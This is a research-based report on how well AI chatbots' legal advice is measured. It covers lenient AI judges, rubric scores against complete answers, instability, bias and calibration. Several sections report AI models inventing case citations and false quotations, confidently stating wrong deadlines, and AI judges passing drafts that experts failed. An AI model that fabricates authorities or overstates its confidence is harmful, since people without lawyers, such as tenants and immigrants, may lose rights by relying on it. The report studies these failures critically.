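Marking all 18 models on LexRubric's 12,337 criteria takes more than 220,000 separate decisions. Few projects can pay lawyers for that, so most use an AI judge. A typical judge works as follows:

1. A program sends the judge the question, the chatbot's answer and the criterion, sometimes with a reference answer written by an expert.
2. The judge decides whether the answer meets the criterion.
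3. The program repeats the process for the remaining criteria and calculates the score.

Other judges grade a whole answer at once or choose between two answers. Either way, researchers should validate the judge by having lawyers mark a sample of the same answers. For PLawBench, Shi and colleagues had three experts grade each response to a sample of at least 10% of the questions in each legal area. They then tested three candidate judges and chose the one whose scores correlated best with the experts'. Chen and colleagues compared their LexRubric judge with three experts and found 79% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.589.

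Correlation with expert marks is a weak check on safety because it does not measure leniency. An AI judge that added 30 points to every expert mark would correlate perfectly with the experts and could still pass answers they had failed. Raw agreement rates also depend on how many experts the judge has to match. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority 51%.

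### The Polish exam and newer judges

The clearest example of an overly generous AI judge comes from Poland. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes about public procurement. In the written part, each model had to draft a judgment. The official examiners and GPT-4o both marked the drafts. GPT-4o had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

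| Model that wrote the judgment | Examiners' mark out of 100 | AI judge's mark out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 |

The pass mark was 50, so the examiners failed all three drafts and the AI judge passed them all comfortably. The examiners' marks for the strongest and weakest drafts differed by 29 points, while the judge's differed by only five. The disagreement was largest on the use of legal provisions, where the examiners gave every draft 0 out of 30 and the judge gave every draft 28. Their marks were much closer on style and language.

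This test was small, with three drafts and an AI judge that is now old. The criteria were also broad. Deciding whether a judgment uses "existing, necessary and applicable laws" takes far more legal knowledge than checking whether an answer mentions Wednesday.

Newer judges have done much better on narrow criteria. Drozdov and colleagues tested three candidate judges against the majority view of their attorneys and found kappas between 0.708 and 0.726, compared with 0.644 between pairs of attorneys. This doesn't show that the judges were better than the attorneys, because a majority view is steadier than one person's marks and therefore easier to match.

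Drozdov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 as the judge partly because it made similar numbers of errors in each direction, wrongly passing 5.6% of all the criteria and wrongly failing 7.0%. But the attorneys had failed only 32.3% of the criteria, so GPT-5.4 passed about one in six of those (5.6 ÷ 32.3). Gemini 3.1 Pro passed about one in eleven of them, though it also failed more criteria that the attorneys had passed. Balanced errors make the average score fairer, but the stricter judge might better protect the tenant from a wrong deadline.

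AI judges can also make mostly one kind of error. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) found that a judge marking answers to questions about statutes wrongly failed 10.8% of the answers, often because they were correct but underspecified, and wrongly passed only 0.9%. The judge's raw agreement with human markers was 88.3%, and the figures imply a kappa of about 0.74. A benchmark that used this judge would probably understate how often answers were right.

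An AI judge that works well on human writing may work less well on the AI writing it has to grade in benchmarks. Nagl and colleagues compared their main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, with five human reviewers, measuring both against grades from the experts who wrote the problems. With a small allowance in its favour, the judge matched or beat three of the five reviewers on human-written solutions but none of them on AI-written ones. Five reviewers are too few for a firm conclusion, but the researchers found a similar drop for all six judges they tested.

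Agreement between AI judges does not establish that experts would agree with them. Chen and colleagues found that other AI judges ranked pairs of models in the same order as the study's main AI judge about 99% of the time, while experts did so 90% of the time. Part of the gap may arise because the experts compared six models, while the AI judges compared all 18, including several very weak ones that are easy to rank. But *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* also found that AI judges were consistent with one another rather than with people.

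In the Thai study, Akarajaradwong and colleagues had 26 AI judges mark the three disputed answers. Twenty-two gave marks in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and none reproduced the strict examiner's marks. Researchers who choose a judge because it agrees with most experts will tend to get one that shares the majority's view. If most lawyers accept "by the middle of next week" and one rejects it as dangerous, the judge will probably accept it too.

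Combining several AI judges reduces the errors they make independently, but it can't remove an error that all of them share. *GPBam* (2026) uses three judges from different developers and cites research on German exam scripts in which the combined marks of three models were closer to the experts' marks than those of the best single model.

### Format and fluency

Good writing can hide legal errors from experts as well as from AI judges. The Polish examiners at first thought the AI-written judgments looked legally sound, and found the faults only when they read more closely. One said GPT-4.1's draft "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". A tenant is much less likely to notice such faults.

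Yang and colleagues tested how well surface features, such as word count, sentence length and the number of headings, could predict which response a marker would choose. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, these features scored 0.67 for the lawyers, 0.57 for GPT-5.4 and 0.75 for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. Claude Opus 4.8 matched the intended order in 89% of its choices, compared with 67% for the lawyers. This may be because it was better at recognising quality or because it was better at picking out the longer response.

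Markers do not always reward length. Nagl and colleagues found that some solutions from leading models exceeded 2,000 words but earned at most half marks for applying the law to the facts and for depth. In JudgmentBench, GPT-5.4 even scored the shorter responses slightly higher when using a rubric. It gave the excellent responses more positive points than the intermediate ones (10.3 against 9.4) but also deducted more (3.0 against 1.9), perhaps because longer responses contain more to penalise.

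A benchmark for the public could test directly whether markers can tell good advice from good presentation. Researchers could give markers two answers to the tenant's question, one with clear headings and confident prose but the wrong deadline, and the other with three plain lines and the right deadline. If a marker prefers the first answer, researchers should not rely on that marker to judge which chatbot is safe for the tenant to use.

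## High average scores and incomplete answers

Even if the markers made no mistakes, researchers would still report an average over hundreds of questions. The tenant gets only one answer, so she needs to know how often a model's answers are complete and correct.

Vals AI's *Immigration Bench* provides the clearest recent figures. Vals AI and the Talent Mobility Fund, a philanthropic programme, put 262 expert-written questions about US immigration law to 25 models. The questions represent seven kinds of user, including employers and university advisers. In the results of 28 October 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, met 75.4% of the criteria for a question on average, but it met every criterion on only 26.3% of the questions, or about 69 of the 262.

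The two figures also reveal how much was missing from the other answers. If 26.3% of the answers scored 100% and all the answers together averaged 75.4%, the incomplete ones averaged:

(75.4 − 26.3) ÷ 0.737 ≈ 67%

The incomplete answers lacked about a third of what the experts had asked for. Vals AI concludes that no model performs well enough for people to trust it with immigration guidance. The figures support the narrower claim that complete answers are uncommon, but they don't show how many of the incomplete ones would have harmed anybody.

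Average scores on short tasks are much higher. As of the start of October, Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 88.5% on Vals AI's *LegalBench*, a leaderboard for short legal reasoning problems. Part of the difference may be that people with immigration questions usually want legal advice, and every model in Immigration Bench was better at explaining general rules than at applying them to the person's situation.

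### From single criteria to whole answers

Suppose that a rubric has ten criteria, that a model has a 90% chance of meeting each one, and that meeting one makes it neither more nor less likely to meet another. The chance of a complete answer is then 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times:

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

A model with a criterion score of 90% would give a complete answer about 35% of the time. With a longer rubric, that percentage would be lower.

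| Chance of meeting each criterion | Complete answers, 10 criteria | Complete answers, 20 criteria | Complete answers, 60 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 6% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 5% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 55% |

On these assumptions, a model would need a criterion score of about 99% to give complete answers nine times in ten, even with a ten-criterion rubric.

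The calculation depends heavily on misses being independent of one another. Without independence, the same criterion score can go with very different whole-answer pass rates. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with ten criteria each and misses 100 of the 1,000 criteria. Its score is 90% however the misses are distributed, but its whole-answer pass rate could be anywhere from 0%, if every answer has one miss, to 90%, if ten answers contain all the misses.

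| How the 100 misses fall | Complete answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| One in every answer | 0 |
| At random | about 35 |
| All ten criteria in each of ten answers | 90 |

The tenant would probably prefer the last of these models. It would give her everything she needed nine times in ten, and she might notice that an answer meeting none of the criteria was bad. The first model would always leave something out, and she could not tell whether the missing item was the statute number or the deadline.

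### Harvey's benchmark and clustered failures

To see how missed criteria are spread across answers, researchers need an average score and a completion rate for the same answers, and many criteria per answer. The best source is a test of work done for lawyers. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) introduced about 1,250 tasks from 24 practice areas, with some 75,000 criteria, or about 60 per task. Each task gives an agent (a model that can open files, run commands and write documents) a client's papers and an instruction of about fifty words. In one task, a fictional buyer is acquiring a software company for $458 million. The agent has to find the contracts that a change of ownership would affect, assess the risk and write a memo for the board. A task counts as complete only if the agent's work meets every criterion.

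Two organisations have since run the benchmark on the same private set of 120 tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reports results for 28 models as of 7 July, and Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* reports them for 44 as of 19 November. The last column of the table below shows how many tasks each model would have completed if its misses had been independent and every task had 60 criteria.

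| Model | Test | Criteria met | Tasks completed | Tasks completed if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | July | 90.1% | 5.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July | 91.1% | 7.5% | 0.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July | 93.6% | 14.2% | 2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 94.6% | 16.3% | 4% |
| Muse Ember | November | 95.5% | 25.0% | 6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | November | 96.3% | 27.1% | 10% |

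The table can't be used to measure progress from July to November, because the tests differ. Artificial Analysis ran the agents with its own software and used a single AI judge. Vals AI used an improved version of Harvey's software, averaged the results of two judges, and had a corrected set of criteria.

Every model completed far more tasks than it would have if it missed criteria independently, which suggests that the misses cluster. One possible explanation is that the rubrics have several criteria for the same legal issue. The acquisition task has 57 criteria but covers only nine issues, with four to nine criteria for each. An agent that overlooks a clause in one contract will miss the criteria on what the clause says, how serious it is, how much money it puts at risk and what to do about it. Suppose an agent had an independent 90% chance of spotting each issue, and met all of an issue's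 criteria if it spotted the issue and none if it didn't. It would complete the task 39% of the time (0.9^9), compared with 0.25% if it had an independent 90% chance of meeting each of the 57 criteria (0.9^57).

Some of the gap could come from differences in rubric length. If half the tasks had 20 criteria and half had 100, the average would still be 60 criteria, but a model with a criterion score of 90% whose misses were independent would complete about 6% of the tasks, nearly all of them tasks with 20 criteria. That is close to what the weaker models in the table achieved, so these results alone don't prove that misses cluster.

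DAPLab's *TaxLab*, a benchmark from Columbia University, provides more direct evidence from tax returns. It traces each wrong entry on a return to the tax rule behind it. The stronger models made most of their remaining mistakes on a few topics. Claude Opus 5.5 was 5.2 times as likely to make a mistake on the deduction for medical and dental costs as it was on average, so its average accuracy would greatly overstate its reliability for a taxpayer with large medical bills.

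The two scores can also rank models differently. In November, Muse Ember came joint second for completed tasks but fifth for criteria. Small differences at the top mean little, though. With 120 tasks, Gemini 4 Argon's lead over Muse Ember is two and a half tasks, and the standard error on a rate of 27% is about four percentage points.

Whole-answer pass rates from different benchmarks are not comparable either. The best model completed 26.3% of the answers in Immigration Bench and 27.1% of the tasks in Harvey's benchmark. But by the same arithmetic as before, the incomplete work in Harvey's benchmark met about 95% of its criteria, compared with 67% for the incomplete immigration answers. Splitting each criterion into several smaller ones that an answer might miss can also lower the whole-answer pass rate, even if the answers do not change.

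### The gap on recent law

Models are most likely to miss points that involve new rules. A model learns from text collected up to a certain date, so it may never have seen a rule that came later. In Immigration Bench, models met 64.0% of the criteria on established law and 7.3% of those on rules from 2025 and 2026.

Switching to another model would hardly help. Vals AI also counted how many criteria at least one of the 25 models met. The pooled figure was about 93% across the whole benchmark but only about 29% for the recent rules. (Even the 93% is of little use to someone seeking help, who would have to consult 25 chatbots and know which of them was right on each point.)

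Web search helps, but the best model using it still met only 43.1% of the criteria on recent rules. That was more than all 25 models together met from memory. Search raised scores most on employers' questions, by an average of 10.4 points, followed by university advisers' questions, by 6.0. One of the employers' questions depended on a March 2026 change to the enforcement of Form I-9, which US employers use to record that a new worker may legally work. No model identified the change without searching.

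Results were similar on a second benchmark, Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, which has 459 scenarios about the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income Americans buy food. As of 12 October 2026, the best model met 76.9% of the criteria. An earlier part of the study tested models with and without web search. When models had to answer immediately, search raised the average score only from 28.2% to 32.7%, and two models did slightly worse with it. Models that searched more did not always give better answers. When models could both search and converse, Kimi K2.6 ran about 58 searches per question and met 56.6% of the criteria, while Claude Opus 4.8 ran about 19 and met 68.1%.

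Search doesn't help when nobody has published the information in a usable form. Vals AI reports that models performed poorly when the answer depended on the procedures of a particular state, county or local office, such as what to do after missing an interview. For immigration, it says the relevant knowledge is spread across two government departments, the immigration courts and the experience of practising lawyers.

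Models' accuracy may also depend less on whether a rule is new than on how much people have written about it. The federal law HR1 changed several SNAP rules. Models did relatively well on the new exceptions to work requirements and worse on the new limits for immigrants. Vals AI suspects that the work requirements had attracted more public discussion, which the models could have learned from. This is a guess, and the benchmark has few questions on immigrants' eligibility. If it is right, tenants could also get worse answers about changes to their state's eviction procedure, which rarely get much national attention.

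An average can hide a gap of this kind. If one criterion in twenty concerns a recent rule, and a model meets 80% of the other criteria but only 7% of these, its overall score is 76%, less than four points below its score on the other criteria. But if the tenant's state had cut the time to respond from ten days to five in January, a model that applies the old rule would give her a deadline five days too late. It would make the same mistake for every tenant in the state, however well it explained the rest of eviction law.

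AI models may give their worst legal advice to the people who most need it to be correct. Immigration Bench includes people with Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, which protects from deportation some immigrants who came to the US as children, and people with Temporary Protected Status, which does the same for nationals of certain countries in crisis. Vals AI counts them among the most vulnerable users. The best model met 63.9% of the criteria for this group, nearly 12 points below its overall average. Someone in this group who relied on that average would expect better advice than the model gave to people like them.

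### Amounts that are right or wrong

Models do much better on questions such as the amount of a tax bill, where an answer is either right or wrong, than on "what do I do", where experts can disagree about what a complete answer contains. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* tests models on the taxes and benefits of 100 US households, with 18 kinds of output such as federal income tax and eligibility for particular programmes. The models get no tools, so they cannot use a calculator or look anything up. In the results of 30 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol got 95.0% of the outputs exactly right, and nine of the 46 models scored above 90%.

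This result is impressive, but the test measures something much narrower than advice. Each question includes the facts about the household and lists the amounts to work out, so a model cannot overlook one. The tenant's question doesn't list what the answer should cover, so to answer it well, a model has to recognise that there is a deadline and that it matters. The correct amounts also come from PolicyEngine's own software, which the organisation describes as "not administrative truth". A score of 95% means that the model's answers matched the software's 95% of the time, and a government office might occasionally calculate a different amount even when they match.

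A model's score also depends on its settings. PolicyBench's required answer format kept Claude Opus 5 from reasoning before it answered, and the model scored 84.0%. When PolicyEngine ran it again with reasoning, it scored 90.0%. The same model may therefore give better or worse answers in different apps.

Even a score of 95% is an average over separate amounts, so if a household had 18 amounts and the errors were independent, a model with that score would get all of them right only 40% of the time. TaxLab tests models on complete tax returns for 55 fictional taxpayers. An accountant has checked the returns, and the model must ask a simulated taxpayer for some of the facts. The highest accuracy on key entries was 91.9%, from Claude Fable 5.1, but the highest share of returns with every key entry correct was 64.0%, from Claude Opus 5.5. The gap between criterion scores and whole-answer pass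 rates therefore appears even when every item has one correct value, so vague or fussy criteria can't be its only cause.

Even so, models have become better at completing whole tax returns. In July 2025, the best models got fewer than a third of returns right in *TaxCalcBench* (2025), although it used different cases and a different method.

### When a missed criterion does no harm

Requiring an answer to meet every criterion is too strict a test of whether advice is safe. Both answers to the tenant would fail under the whole-answer pass rate, although Answer A left out only minor points and Answer B left out the deadline.

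Real benchmarks contain many criteria that matter less than a deadline. Harvey's rubrics cover formatting choices as well as facts and dates. In the July test, Artificial Analysis also required an agent to save its work under the exact filename in the instructions, although a lawyer could still open and use an excellent memo with the wrong name.

On TaxLab, Claude Fable 5.1 reached the correct final result on 81.8% of returns. No model got every key entry right on more than 64.0% of them, so at least 17.8% of Claude Fable 5.1's returns, more than one in six, had at least one key entry wrong but still ended with the correct result. An incorrect entry may cause trouble later, but for many taxpayers the final result is what counts.

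A conversation in Public Benefits Bench shows that an answer can leave out a required fact and still keep someone safe. The person asked how long unspent SNAP benefits stay on a card in Missouri after eligibility ends. According to the experts' notes, Missouri cancels each payment 274 days after issuing it, even if the person has been using the card. The model could not confirm this because the state had not published its rule and kept its policy memos behind a password. Its answer explained the two rules that federal law allows, stated that it was unclear which one applied, and recommended spending each payment within nine months. This answer would fail a criterion such as "states Missouri's rule," but a person who followed the advice would not lose any benefits.

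Faults in the test also affect whole-answer pass rates more than criterion scores. Before the November run, Harvey removed 17 criteria that no answer could meet. If the 120 private tasks have about 60 criteria each, those 17 made up roughly 0.2% of the total and barely affected criterion scores. But if each belonged to a different task, no model could have completed more than 86% of the tasks.

Errors by AI judges have a similar effect. When Vals AI compared its judge for Public Benefits Bench with experts, the judge wrongly failed 15 of the 82 criteria that the experts had passed. Questions in that benchmark have seven criteria on average. At that error rate, and if errors were independent, the judge would give full marks to a perfect answer on a seven-criterion question only 24% of the time. The sample was small and the judge's errors may well cluster, but a low whole-answer pass rate can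 still come partly from the marking. Researchers should therefore report how often their judge wrongly fails a criterion.

Grupen and colleagues defend the strict rule by arguing that a report identifying eight of ten risks in a deal "is not 80% useful; it is materially incomplete", because either of the missing risks could change the price or surface after the sale. They are right about missed risks, and their point is even stronger for the tenant, who has nobody to check her answer, whereas a partner may catch an omission in a junior lawyer's memo. But their argument only justifies failing a memo for omissions that matter, not for its formatting.

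A better measure would fail an answer only for a harmful omission, so only the criteria that protect the reader would be mandatory. The Immigration Bench results leave the share of answers that would pass very uncertain. About 26 of every 100 answers from the best model were complete. If 60 of the other 74 lacked only minor points, 86 would be free of harmful omissions. If only 10 did, 36 would be. Both figures are consistent with the published scores, but they would justify very different advice to the public.

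Researchers could narrow the range without running any model again by having lawyers mark which missed criteria could have hurt the person asking. The lawyers would have to do this separately for each question. For example, the possibility of a payment plan is a minor point for a tenant who can prove that she paid part of the rent and wants to contest the rest, but a payment plan may be the only way for a tenant who owes all of it to stay.

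## Changing answers and errors that are hard to see

Suppose lawyers did this work and found that 80% of a model's answers were safe to follow. The tenant would still need to know whether hers was one of them. She could ask again and see whether the answer changed, ask the chatbot how sure it was, or look up the law it cited. Each check can expose some bad answers, but a wrong answer can pass all three.

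### Why identical questions get different answers

A model is stable if it reaches the same conclusion when asked the same question again. Models are often unstable because chance affects what they write. A model produces its answer one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece, and the chatbot normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. If tenants ask how many days they have to respond, and "five" has a probability of 70% and "ten" has 30%, about three in ten will be told ten days.

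Developers can remove most of this randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model always pick the most likely piece of text. The answer can still change. Computers round off long decimals, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on which server handles the question and how busy it is. When two words are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model writes, which affects the rest of the answer. Developers also update their models, and a chatbot that searches the web may find different pages the next day.

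Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, measured how often a model reverses its legal conclusion when asked the same question again. They took 500 US federal appeals in which one of the three judges had dissented. They used OpenAI's o1 to condense each case into the facts and the best arguments for each side, and to change the names. They then asked three models who should win, 20 times per question, with the temperature at zero. If a model chose one party 14 times and the other six times, its stability on that question was 70%. They called a model unstable on a question if it chose each party at least once.

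Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. The researchers also tried o1 on 50 of the questions. It was unstable on 14, although its temperature was fixed at 1.

All of these models are now old, and the questions had divided experienced judges. A legal expert who compared opposite answers from the same model found no unsound analysis in them. The answers differed in the weight given to each argument, as two lawyers' answers might. But a person who asks once sees only one conclusion and can't tell that the next person got the opposite. The difficulty of the questions explains only part of the instability, because only 24 of the 500 questions were unstable for all three models.

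### The same score with different errors

A benchmark that asks each question once can't detect whether a model's answers change. On a 100-question test, one model might get the first 20 questions wrong on Monday, the next 20 wrong on Tuesday, and so on until Friday, while another gets the same 20 wrong every day. Both models would score 80% each day.

| | Errors that move | Errors that stay |
|---|---|---|
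| Score each day | 80% | 80% |
| Questions right all week | 0 | 80 |
| Questions wrong all week | 0 | 20 |

The first model gives the tenant a wrong answer on some days, but if she asked it every day and went with the majority, she would always be right. The second would give her the same wrong answer each time.

Tests on 2026 models show both patterns. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten systems on questions about contracts, which are very different from a tenant's questions but have agreed right answers. Each system had to decide whether a contract supported a statement, contradicted it or did not mention it. For each of 30 contracts, the researchers asked about one statement 12 times, three times in each of four formats. GPT-5.6-Terra averaged 80.6% accuracy, but it was right all 12 times on only 20 of the 30 statements. It gave the same wrong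 answer every time on two and changed its answer on the other eight.

The average can hide these changes completely. GPT-5.6-Terra got 75 of 90 answers right both when asked about one statement alone and when asked about all 17 statements for the contract at once. But seven answers changed: three went from wrong to right, three from right to wrong, and one from one wrong answer to another.

Some models answer much more consistently than others. When Zhang and colleagues sent the same request 12 times, GPT-5.6-Terra changed its answer on six of the 30 statements, Claude Sonnet 5 on one, and Gemini 3.5 Flash on none, though Gemini was wrong all 12 times on five statements. Newer models aren't reliably more consistent, according to research cited in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026).

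If the tenant asks twice and gets two different deadlines, she knows not to rely on either. Two matching answers tell her less, because they can both be wrong. On 93 further contracts, Zhang and colleagues looked at the statements where a model gave the same answer all 12 times, which is more times than most people would ask. Those answers were still wrong 8% of the time for Claude Sonnet 5 and 11% for GPT-5.6-Terra, compared with 15% and 20% for all their answers.

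### Wording and details that should not matter

Real people also phrase the same question differently. One tenant might type "Do I have to leave by Wednesday?" and another "I don't have to leave by Wednesday, right?"

In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models about 138 insurance disputes, phrasing each question in nine ways. One dispute was over whether a satnav counts as a car "accessory". Some phrasings asked whether the policy covered the person, with the options given as "yes or no" or "no or yes". Others asked, for example, whether the policy did not cover the person, or whether the model agreed or disagreed that it did. The model reached the same conclusion under all nine phrasings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

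That result probably overstates the problem for today's chatbots. Most of the models were small or had little training beyond their initial training on text, and one phrasing asked whether the model disagreed that the person was not covered, which would confuse many people. GPT-4, whose answers best matched people's, was fully consistent on only five of the disputes, but it reached the same conclusion under at least seven phrasings on 125 of them. Awkward phrasings explain only part of the inconsistency, because without the four that caused the most trouble, the models were still fully consistent only 33% of the time.

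Newer models can also be sensitive to format. In the contract tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 14 of 90 answers when the researchers asked for the same item last in a list instead of first, and 12 of those went from right to wrong. Repeating a question word for word would not reveal this. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) found that an AI judge can become steadier when someone repeats a request and less steady when someone rewords it, so researchers need to test both repetition and rewording.

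Answers can also depend on facts that the law treats as irrelevant. In *Gender Bias in LLMs*, Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) wrote a divorce case under Czech law, which is formally gender-neutral, and asked four models how the parents should divide care of their children. One version named the parents Adam and Eve, and the other called them Parent1 and Parent2. In each run, one parent had a serious problem, such as heavy drinking or violence towards the other parent. The researchers ran every combination 20 times.

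All four models gave the parent with the problem a larger average share of care when that parent was Eve rather than Adam. The gap was widest for Claude Haiku 4.5, which gave Eve 48.9% and Adam 31.3%. With neutral labels the shares were 34.5% and 31.7%, so most of the gap appeared only when the parents had names.

These results are preliminary, and the researchers did not test their statistical significance. Strangely, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a violent Adam 27% of the care and a violent Eve 68%, compared with about 30% for either parent under neutral labels. The model may sometimes have reported the other parent's share by mistake, but this is hard to check because the researchers generally didn't keep the full replies. A model might also favour mothers because Czech courts gave them sole custody in 64.5% of cases in 2024, but that would hardly explain giving most of the care to a violent parent.

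If the bias is real, the person it harms is unlikely to discover it. A father who reads that he can expect a third of his children's time would have to ask again as a mother to find out that the answer changes.

### Invented cases and real cases misused

A fabricated authority is a nonexistent case, statute or quotation that a model cites. Legal citations have a regular form, so a model can write a plausible one without looking anything up. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed a brief citing six court opinions that ChatGPT had invented.

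Searching a legal database will usually expose an invented case, but not always. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that after the judge in *Mata* attached one of the invented opinions to his 2023 ruling as an example, the two main databases for lawyers, Westlaw and Lexis, added the opinion's full text and linked the citations inside it. They removed the text within days. Both have also occasionally linked an invented case to a real one with the same citation, so someone who clicked would have found a genuine opinion about something else.

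Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about filings with invented or distorted material from AI. One entry from April 2026 concerns a self-represented litigant in Texas who cited two fabricated cases. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database had 2,334 cases worldwide by late November. The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools, and doesn't consider the total large.

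People without lawyers account for most of these filings. UNC Law Library reports that they were responsible for about 60% of the 1,058 US cases in Charlotin's database at the start of June. In Canada, Law360 Canada found 111 decisions that mentioned fictitious cases, and self-represented litigants had submitted them in 87 (78%). *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Lee (2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October. At least 24 self-represented litigants in the US had received fines when Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* appeared.

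These counts include only the errors that a court noticed and wrote about. They can't show how likely a chatbot's answer is to contain an invented case, because that would require knowing how many answers people relied on, including the sound ones. Self-represented litigants may also file more documents written with AI than lawyers do, so the shares don't prove that they are more careless.

Courts are more likely to miss an error when the model cites a real case for something the case does not say. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* explains that such a case will pass a citation check, and a quick skim may even confirm that it concerns a related area of law. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) found that fabricated citations were the most common type of incident up to mid-December 2025, but misrepresented precedents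 and false quotations were also frequent.

The mix of errors may since have shifted towards subtler ones. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a US federal appeals court that said in February that the problem is now often false quotations or false statements of law. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotations but left the false legal claims in the brief. If more errors now take this form, the falling count exaggerates how much filings have improved.

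Developers of specialist research tools tried to prevent both kinds of error by having the model retrieve real legal documents before it answers. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, *Hallucination Free?*, which found that leading tools of this kind still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. *Hallucination Free?* counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. The tools have changed since, so the range is not an estimate of their current error rates, but it shows that an answer can cite real sources and still be wrong.

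### How sure a model is

The tenant could also ask the chatbot how confident it is. Whether that helps depends on the model's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence each, about 80 of them will be right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) measures overconfidence as confidence minus accuracy, so a model that averages 95% confidence but is right 80% of the time is overconfident by 15 points. The study found that models were generally more accurate when more confident. But they became more overconfident as questions got harder, and were overconfident on logic questions from the US law school admission test.

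A model can be accurate and still badly calibrated. ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 leading models on 200 multiple-choice questions using the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated confidence, and o is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer adds 0.36 to the total if the model was 60% sure and 0.90 if it was 95% sure, so confident errors raise the score most. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several reasonably accurate models scored worse than a person would by guessing at random and honestly reporting the odds of being right. But none of the questions were about law.

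In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) counted the confident errors that three chatbots made on legal questions. In early 2026 they gave the chatbots 60 problems in Indian contract law, using the same apps as the public, and asked for a verdict and a confidence score from 1 to 10.

| Chatbot | Right | Wrong | Wrong with confidence of 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
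| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 53 | 7 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 46 | 14 | 9 |
| Meta AI | 41 | 19 | 19 |

All of Meta AI's errors came with a confidence of at least 9, so a person who trusted only answers rated 9 or higher would still have accepted every error.

One of Perplexity's errors resembles the one that could make the tenant lose her home. The law required at least 30 days' written notice before a buyer could claim certain costs, but Perplexity made up a "7-day cure period", even though it searches the web before it answers.

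The test was small, and John and colleagues do not present the results as a formal measure of calibration. Its design may also have inflated the confidence scores, because the researchers told the chatbots to answer as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict. A chatbot might express more doubt to a tenant who asks in her own words.

### What a warning or a source can reveal

Many chatbots carry a standing notice that they can make mistakes. The notice appears with both right and wrong answers, so it can't help the tenant tell which kind she has. If 20 of 100 answers are wrong, the chance that hers is wrong remains 20%. A warning shown with only some answers could help her much more. If it appeared on 15 of the wrong answers and eight of the right ones, 65% of the answers with a warning would be wrong (15 ÷ 23), compared with 6% of those without one (5 ÷ 77).

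But a selective warning has to identify the likely errors. If the chatbots in the Indian test had shown a warning whenever their confidence was below 9, it would have appeared on three of ChatGPT's seven errors, five of Perplexity's 14 and none of Meta AI's. A general notice may still help by prompting people to check. Experience also seems to prompt checking, since law students surveyed by John and colleagues reported checking more if they had repeatedly encountered invented citations.

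A cited source helps the tenant more when it is easy to check. If the answer links to the state court's page on eviction deadlines, she can confirm the deadline in a few minutes. If it cites a court opinion, she has to find the relevant passage, work out whether it is the court's ruling or one side's argument, and check whether a later case changed the law. Lawyers are trained to do this, yet they were responsible for about 40% of the US cases in Charlotin's database. Many of them probably never checked their sources, so these cases are better evidence that people skip the check than that it is too hard.

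Checking only some of the sources leaves a large risk of missing a false one. If one of eight citations is false and the tenant looks up two at random, she has a 25% chance of finding it. Checking from the top down may be even worse. Restrepo and colleagues argue that a long run of accurate text can build a reader's trust just before a fabrication appears. Their argument rests on a highly simplified mathematical model and a simulated brief, so it doesn't establish how often this happens in practice.

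Checking sources helps least when the chatbot leaves something out. If it explains eviction law correctly and cites three real statutes but omits the deadline, every source the tenant opens could confirm what she has read, and she still would not know that she has to act by Wednesday.

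## Facts that people leave out and questions the model should ask

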